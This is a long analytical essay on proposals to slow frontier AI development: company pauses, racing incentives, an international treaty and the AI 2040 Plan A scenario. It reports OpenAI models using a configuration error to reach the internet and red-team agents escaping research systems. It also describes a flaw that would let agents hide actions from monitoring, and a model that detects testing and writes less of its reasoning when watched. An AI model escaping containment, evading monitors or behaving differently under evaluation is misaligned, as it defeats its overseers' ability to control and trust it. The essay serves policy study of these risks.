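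Eight days later an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. On 29 September President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

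The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after the September pause, but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival holding back out of solidarity would have had no public notice of the restart for three weeks.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said these flaws had let agents "move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. But in October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds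 of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the two nonprofits had not checked the patches.

### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

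Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the delay has a much smaller effect than that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model will still use much of what the company learns in that time.

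Lifland is more hopeful about another of Amodei's measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delays add up because the wait recurs with each new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would put off the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

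A waiting period is the closest thing in current policy to a direct control on the speed of takeoff, but it would have to be very long to stretch takeoff over centuries. If superintelligence were ten generations of models away, spreading those generations over 300 years would require a wait of about thirty years after each one.

People outside Anthropic can't easily confirm even the six-week delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October filing for a public share sale. The newsletter concedes that this makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in such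 a filing carries legal risk.

Anthropic has also moved staff, which is a bigger sacrifice than changing a date. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei says he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

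### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented scores below combine profit and safety, with company A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

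A regulator can change this by penalising the company that races. Racing earns a company one extra point, so the penalty times the chance of detection has to exceed 1. A penalty of 2 works only if the regulator catches more than half of offenders, but a penalty of 10 works if it catches more than a tenth.

Inspection can help even without penalties, because it lets the other company respond. Suppose companies A and B agree to slow down for a year, but A cheats from the first day, and B finds out after a fraction t of the year and starts racing too. If A scores 4 for a full year of racing alone and 1 for a full year in which both race, its total is 4t + 1(1 − t), or 1 + 3t. That is less than the 3 it would get for keeping the agreement as long as t is below two-thirds, so inspectors have up to eight months to catch the cheating.

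AI that does AI research makes the problem harder. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that a company pausing for a month today falls about a month behind. If AI could do all of a rival's research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time and widen the gap further as its AI improved. In the table, this raises the reward for racing alone. If that reward rises from 4 to 10, inspectors have to catch a cheat in under three months, and the expected penalty has to exceed 7.

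The table may be too pessimistic about what the leaders want. If they think a race could end in disaster, a company might prefer slowing down together to winning. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2. Then A should slow down whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same, and trustworthy information about B could be enough to persuade A, without any penalty for racing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. That complaint makes most sense if OpenAI would slow down once it knew its rivals had.

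Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow AI: the heads of the companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. But he said the company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things". Even an agreement among a small group can be hard to maintain. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five would keep it is only 59%.

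The pauses of 2026 were unilateral, so the simple table can't fully explain them. One reason may be that the companies lost little by pausing. Another is that caution has benefits, such as attracting recruits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then tend to become interested in the same practices.

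In September, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that talk of slowing down had unsettled some startups that buy the companies' models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### What the companies would have to measure

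An agreement to slow down needs a definition of "too fast", and OpenAI proposed one on the same day that Amodei's second essay came out. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

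The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, had reported the idea a week earlier. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it had ten equally likely options, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is easy to calculate and harder to argue about than whether a model is dangerous. But companies can compare scores only if they test on the same text and divide it into words in the same way, and a model that was trained on the text will look better than it is. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at research without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests,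 and has promised to publish its own scores.

Checkpoints are one of two kinds of rule that Rodriguez compares. Under them, a company stops when a model shows a dangerous ability and continues once it can prove that the model is under control. This is attractive because the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does, but it depends on the quality of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, detected about half the time that it was being tested. When told that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

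A speed limit would instead cap the compute a company may use for training and raise the cap slowly. It doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous model, and it takes effect before there is such a model to steal. But the cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Lifland prefers caps on the compute used for AI research over Amodei's plan to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

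### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano has argued against AI companies waiting to slow down, though a company might reasonably wait until the danger is clearer and AI can help with safety research. He made the argument in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He serves on the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but was speaking for himself.

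Paul Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, there is a good chance that someone would steal the system or the methods for building it, or that it would leak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as adding that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice in time that things were going wrong. Christiano therefore wants the companies to slow down until they have the security and oversight to stop later, when stopping will matter most.

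A delay spent on security may even protect a company's lead. Suppose a company is seven months ahead, with a 50% chance that theft will wipe out its lead. Its expected lead is 3.5 months. Stopping completely for six weeks would cut the lead to about 5.6 months, but the expected lead would still grow if the security work reduced the chance of theft to below about 38%. If Lifland is right that the present delay sets the company back only days, a much smaller reduction in the risk would be enough.

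Christiano sees the matter as urgent because he thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%, and that a takeover is possible within six to twelve months. He says these numbers are subjective and that no set of similar past events could provide better ones. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called October's surge of AI results in mathematics an alarming warning, because machine learning research resembles mathematics and could speed up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute.

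Someone who thinks his odds are far too high could still accept the argument about brakes, which requires only that the companies might one day need to stop and can't yet do so safely. The July intrusions are fairly strong evidence for the second point, since OpenAI's models got out of the environment meant to contain them.

### Preparations that make sense either way

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are much less certain. They think the July letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They find the first two plausible but unproven. Limited compute, limited data or diminishing returns might keep AI improving at about its current rate.

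They want the United States to take "low-regret" steps, which would be valuable if the danger is real and have few downsides if it isn't. They don't conclude that the country should slow AI now. They think good preparation might even let AI advance faster and spread more widely than it does today without unacceptable risk.

Better protection for model weights is clearly worthwhile whether or not AI ever automates research, because theft is expensive either way. Reliable monitoring of AI agents is also worthwhile, since companies already suffer when agents break into systems. Embedded evaluators cost little and would let outsiders check claims like Anthropic's. Stockpiles of protective equipment would be useful in any pandemic. A compulsory 90-day wait after every advance is harder to defend, because it would delay useful research even if the danger turned out to be small. A government could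 still write the rule in advance and decide later whether to bring it into force.

### Whether people who feared AI sped it up

Landau-Taylor thinks that the people who want to slow AI helped start the race by arguing that superintelligence was achievable and enormously powerful, which inspired others to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, to which Thiel donated. Elon Musk and Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference a few months before they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the same movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Landau-Taylor says that he raised this danger with two of the movement's leaders in 2013, and that both agreed it was plausible.

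People worried about AI helped to found the leading companies, but these connections don't show how much later AI would have arrived without them. Much of the essential research came from people with other motives, including the 2012 image-recognition work that revived neural networks and the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Landau-Taylor could answer that spending so much money on that design so early took unusual conviction. He is probably right that the warnings brought forward some of the investment, but nobody has a good estimate of how much this sped up AI.

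Amodei argues in his defence that several organisations could build powerful AI anyway, so it matters how the leading ones behave. A careful company in the lead can show that good practices are possible and lead its rivals to adopt them. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic gets others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the strategy works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

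Landau-Taylor also denies that slowing down helps. He says its supporters can't explain how going slower would produce more care, except through Yudkowsky's hope that people will first make themselves much more intelligent. The pauses of 2026 show one modest way it can. OpenAI paused, had its agents attack its own systems, and repaired the weaknesses they found.

His argument applies more strongly to long delays. He says that institutions get better and worse over time and that American ones have lately been getting worse, so an arbitrary delay could as easily put superintelligence in the hands of a less competent government. Over three centuries, a guided transition would probably pass through several periods of good and bad government. The people guiding it would have to recognise a good period and act before it ended, and they might themselves belong to a bad one.

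He estimates that Yudkowsky's plan would take fifty years even on wildly optimistic assumptions, with 25 years to learn how to enhance human intelligence and another 25 for the enhanced children to grow up and start work. He thinks one or more centuries is more likely, and that a worldwide ban of that length is nearly impossible.

His main prediction was that a government persuaded of AI's importance would take over the research for military purposes. So far the White House has instead chosen a voluntary accord with the companies and a hotline with China for AI incidents, neither of which slows AI development much.

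### How the companies do on the four tests

Company leaders can do very little to exclude other developers, because they control only their own laboratories. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, which limits how long the American companies could stop, even together, without an agreement that included Chinese developers.

The longest planned halt to training so far is weeks long, but companies have held back finished models for longer. According to Amodei, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. However, a company can keep using a withheld model in its own research, so delaying a release may do little to slow development of the next model.

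Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion, will further test how long the company can sustain a slowdown, because it now has public shareholders. It warned investors before the listing that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. That warning makes a short pause easier to defend, but a pause of several years would threaten the value of the whole company.

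AI company leaders have a mixed record of keeping their commitments. Anthropic dropped its original pledge to pause, then paused anyway. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but in 2026 it stopped its most important training twice. In both cases the leaders did more than their written rules required, though they were equally free to do less. OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants every leading company to make the same commitment. No company has yet had to choose between keeping that commitment and going ahead with a system it was ready to build.

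The companies have made progress on security, where engineers can find a flaw and fix it within days. Alignment is likely to take much longer, and Lifland thinks it needs many years of slowdown. Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, is working on an alternative in case current methods fail. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he puts the chance that this will work closer to 10% than 50%.

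## A treaty to halt superintelligence research

A treaty could stop rival laboratories abroad, which company leaders can't do by stopping their own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted the articles of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. It has no expiry date, so it could in principle last for centuries, though they don't ask for that.

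### Who signs, and what they may train

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. Scher and colleagues want nearly every other country to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, but would mostly refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

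The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

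Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict which abilities a given amount of training will produce. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Under the treaty, anyone who exceeds these limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. As with Baruch's rule for atomic plants, inspectors don't have to work out what the builders intended.

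### Chips, inspectors and force

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Every 90 days, countries would update a register of the chips' types, locations and, where possible, serial numbers. They would need permission to move chips. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

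Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of that size isn't much of a threat at today's efficiency. Larger clusters are more dangerous but easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

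At the declared sites, inspectors would watch the chips in person and through cameras, and measure their power use and network traffic. They could rerun some of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting people use existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

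A country that suspected a hidden site could request a special inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. This veto makes the treaty easier for a great power to accept than Baruch's plan, which banned vetoes, but the two countries would have to rely heavily on their own spies to catch each other cheating.

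Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

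The attacks that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents were on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. They are little evidence of whether anyone would dare to bomb a data centre in China or the United States.

The exact conditions for ending the halt are open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

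### The costs its authors admit

Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. Inspections could leak military or commercial secrets, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. Governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also admit that governments don't yet want such a treaty.

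In late 2025 they believed the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that AI progress could weaken it, which has probably begun. The draft focuses on training and lets people keep running existing models, which was fairly safe while those models could do little AI research. Anthropic says AI now does a good part of its research, so inspectors would also have to check what the models in large data centres were working on. That is harder and more intrusive than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

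### Why a long halt has to restrain knowledge

A limit on computation works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of it, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If efficiency improves by a fraction g each year, then:

compute needed after T years = compute needed today / (1 + g)^T

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed falls in 10 years by | In 100 years by | In 300 years by | Time to fall 100 times |
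|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 59,000 times | | | 4 years |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 14,000 times | 2.6 trillion times | 48 years |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | 20 times | 463 years |

Two cells in the table are empty because physical limits would almost certainly stop threefold yearly improvement long before a century was up. The last column matters because the treaty's upper training limit is a hundred times its lower one. Once efficiency has improved a hundredfold, anyone can train, without asking permission, a model as capable as those the treaty was meant to ban. After ten years of threefold yearly improvement, a training run that would now take a hidden cluster of 16 H100s two years would take 18 minutes.

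Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives the study's range as a halving of the compute needed every 5 to 14 months, or a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The more recent estimate by Genewein and colleagues is also about threefold.

A halt would slow efficiency research, because fewer people would work on it and they would have fewer chips for experiments. But for the hundredfold margin to last 300 years under fixed treaty limits, efficiency could improve by no more than about 1.5% a year. It would have to double about seventy times more slowly than it does now.

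Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The people enforcing a three-century treaty could miss two inventions of that size, but a third would more than use up the margin.

The technical body could keep lowering the limits as methods improved. But if it cut the 16-chip limit to a third of its level each year, the limit would fall below one chip within three years, and the body would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

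### What policing research would involve

The treaty would therefore ban or monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across sites that inspectors can't see, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, could continue.

Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and punished those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Governments might also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

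At first the agencies might have few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. The less compute a dangerous project needs, the more of these people the agencies have to worry about.

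Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce because much of the knowledge is already public. Governments might also cheat. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the treaty that banned it. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research with high confidence would be "extremely scary in itself".

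Enforcement might get easier with time, because everyone who now knows how to train a frontier model will be dead in a century, and the skill could become rare if nobody teaches it. But inspectors need the same knowledge to recognise a violation, and alignment researchers need much of it too. The coalition would have to keep teaching a small, trusted group, similar to dath ilan's Keepers, who would then be the only people who knew how to build frontier models.

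### The request for a few centuries

In *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, Shapira interviews Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who puts the chance of doom from AI at 50%. Miller has proposed a far longer delay than the treaty's drafters expect. In an online exchange with Miller, Manuel recalls hearing him suggest a pause of "just a few centuries" on a podcast and asks whether he really thinks that is viable.

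Miller grants that it "may not be likely". He says he mainly wanted to remind people that AI could be a change comparable to the evolution of multicellular life or human intelligence. Such changes normally take hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of years, while technology companies plan around quarterly profits.

The comparison conveys how much is at stake, but it doesn't support any particular length of delay. Evolution is slow because it works through random variation over many generations, not because it involves any caution. People who can plan and run experiments might need far less time, or they might waste the whole delay.

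### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause was a real possibility and would probably be bad. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that laws with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Governments might ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant.

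Barnett expects governments to likewise extend a short AI pause if they demand proof of safety, because an AI might hide its intentions even from careful examiners. Chips and ideas would also accumulate during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in AI abilities, which would give governments another reason to extend it.

His main objection is that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Governments can't even eliminate tax havens, and a country that built advanced AI could gain much more than a tax haven does. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware ten times more expensive might lose its effect in about a decade.

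He also argues, from an estimate of the brain's computing power, that 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That is the treaty's upper limit, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in two years. The estimate is rough, but it suggests the treaty's hardware limits might not prevent human-level AI if someone found much better algorithms.

One critic replied that people and governments would abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, a police state is less likely, but because the pause would end first. Another pointed out that a moratorium could still let experts approve particular kinds of AI once they knew how to make them safe, much as countries ban nuclear tests and still run nuclear power stations. The comparison with tax havens is also weaker than it looks, because a country that hosted banned AI research would need chips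 from a handful of factories and could be threatened with bombing.

Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. He pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow ordinary morality about as well as an adult. The July 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's models make GPT-4's good behaviour much weaker grounds for opposing a pause, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

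### Carlsmith's case for building brakes

In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith favours building the ability to restrain AI without committing in advance to use it. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic futures only by slowing AI, refusing ever to slow it means accepting extinction in those futures.

He also thinks rival states may find it easier to hold back than people assume. Suppose a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, which hardly any advantage could justify. As with the two AI companies, mutual trust could be enough for both to wait, unless one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

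Carlsmith supports a delay of at least a few years in a world that could coordinate well. He estimates that other existential risks come to about 0.1% a year and that about 0.75% of people die each year. On these estimates, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get.

This standard is hard to meet for a plan lasting centuries. Even a risk that starts at 100% can't fall by one percentage point a year for more than a century. At 0.1 points a year, the risk would have to fall by 30 points over 300 years, and research would still have to lower it by at least 0.1 points in each of the last years, even though researchers usually solve the easier problems first.

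Carlsmith thinks a large real-world coalition could use control of chips to prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer. He calls the difficulty of restricting algorithms a serious and "potentially fatal" barrier to a pause lasting decades. He also worries that a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could abuse its power, and that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states.

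It would also be hard to let AI development resume safely. Within one country, a company can show its evidence of safety to a neutral regulator. China and the United States have no neutral body above them, and each would expect the other's officials to pass on what they learned from such evidence, including better algorithms that could speed up any covert project.

Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Each year of delay also puts more chips in more places and gives governments time to build secret data centres. This is a strong argument for registering chips now, but a weaker one for an immediate halt, because a country could register its chips and build secure data centres before anyone had to stop training.

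### What people would do with the time

Carlsmith wants to use the time largely to get AI systems to do alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be an irresponsible gamble, because an early system might be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and one strong enough to solve it might be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, people have to do most of the work themselves and the halt has to be much longer.

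Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would use the halt to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's geniuses are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, and Landau-Taylor's most optimistic figure was fifty years. The enhanced people might seek power. They would probably also have to work on real AI systems eventually, with the same dangers as before.

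A computer copy of a human brain could work much faster than a biological brain. Carlsmith thinks scientists are still far from making a copy they could trust, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so more funding could help a lot. The treaty could be an obstacle, because running such copies would take many chips, and Scher and colleagues want the treaty to allow restrictions on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, if that research seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

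### The treaty and the four tests

The treaty would be most effective at keeping others from building superintelligence in its first few years, while dangerous training still needed thousands of chips and only a few factories could make them. After that, it would depend more and more on policing research, which no government has managed on this scale.

Whether the treaty lasts depends on two governments that distrust each other. Countries have withdrawn from nuclear arms treaties at a rate of 1% a year. At that rate, a halt would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years and a 5% chance of lasting 300. The penalty for leaving might make this treaty last longer than those did. But it also gives a country that wants to leave a good reason to cheat first, since it would lose its chips if it left openly.

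The rivalry between the United States and China helps with fidelity, because each would watch the other for cheating. But no one has a similar check on the two acting together. As long as they are the only members of the Executive Council, they can amend the treaty without any other country's vote and exempt a project from the training limits. They could therefore agree to build superintelligence together while everyone else remained bound by the halt.

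Progress is the treaty's weakest point. Researchers could succeed for years on models below the training limit and still not know whether their methods would work on a superintelligence. Testing the methods on more capable models would mean relaxing the halt, and AI 2040 Plan A tries to avoid this by continuing to build AI slowly. Either council member could also refuse to end the halt, even if everyone else thought alignment was solved. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a covert project will succeed and the risk of building superintelligence themselves. The halt could then end because it was failing, with alignment still unsolved.

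## AI 2040 Plan A, a slowdown of about ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed current plan for a deliberate transition. Unlike the treaty, it would let AI keep improving, but slowly and under inspection. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group wrote its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, as a forecast, but it offers this one as a recommendation, calling it the "least bad plan we currently know of".

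The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically and thwarts America when that serves their interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about governments' choices. The scenario is therefore more useful for working out what a ten-year slowdown would require than for judging whether governments would attempt one.

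### The story from 2027 to 2040

In AI 2040's scenario, AI companies grow richer and their systems more capable in 2027 and 2028, but people still manage the AI agents that write software. By the 2028 election, AI is the subject American voters discuss most. The new president could let the companies race, use America's few months' lead over China to work on safety, or do that and also sabotage Chinese AI. Another option is a complete shutdown, which AI 2040 calls Plan S. Plan A is a deal with China.

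The two countries make the deal in 2029. China accepts because it also fears losing control of AI. It is also losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. AI development stops for about six months while both governments install the equipment they need to check on each other.

They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories can make. They find most existing chips easily, because giant data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep records of their customers. Nearly all the chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost less than $10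 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Kokotajlo would now change the order of events by having the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so by his own estimate a deal in 2029 has about an even chance of coming too late. Regulating American companies first would let China catch up slightly, but he thinks it would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

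From the early 2030s, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models in the licensed data centres. No model may exceed a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. Most of the improvement comes from more compute, because the governments restrain new algorithms. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

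This slowdown would still feel very fast. The economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. All Americans receive a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for falling prices. If people became this rich, waiting would be much easier for them than under a full halt. But the figures come from the project's own economic model, and most economists don't expect anything close to them.

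In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. By then AI is about as good as the best human experts in every profession, which puts it just short of superintelligence as defined here. Secure data centres and constant monitoring by people and other AI systems keep the AI from escaping or acting without permission. AI 2040 Plan A chooses this level because it considers such AI strong enough to do alignment research and still weak enough to control.

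In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one critic doubted that people could live alongside millions of human-level AIs for ten years and still have a choice about handing over power. A defender replied that if people couldn't control AI at that level, governments would have to stop at a lower level. That is reasonable if governments notice the problem before AI reaches human level.

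The AIs then work on alignment. Since people can't fully trust them at first, researchers use whatever honest work they can get from them to build AI that deserves more trust. Billions of copies of that AI finish the alignment work, ideally by designing a new kind of AI whose safety people can prove. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. A billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might need only a few years.

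Numbers like these can make the plan look safer than it is, because copies of one system are likely to share its blind spots. A misaligned AI might also hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Kokotajlo himself cites such hidden failures as a core reason alignment is difficult.

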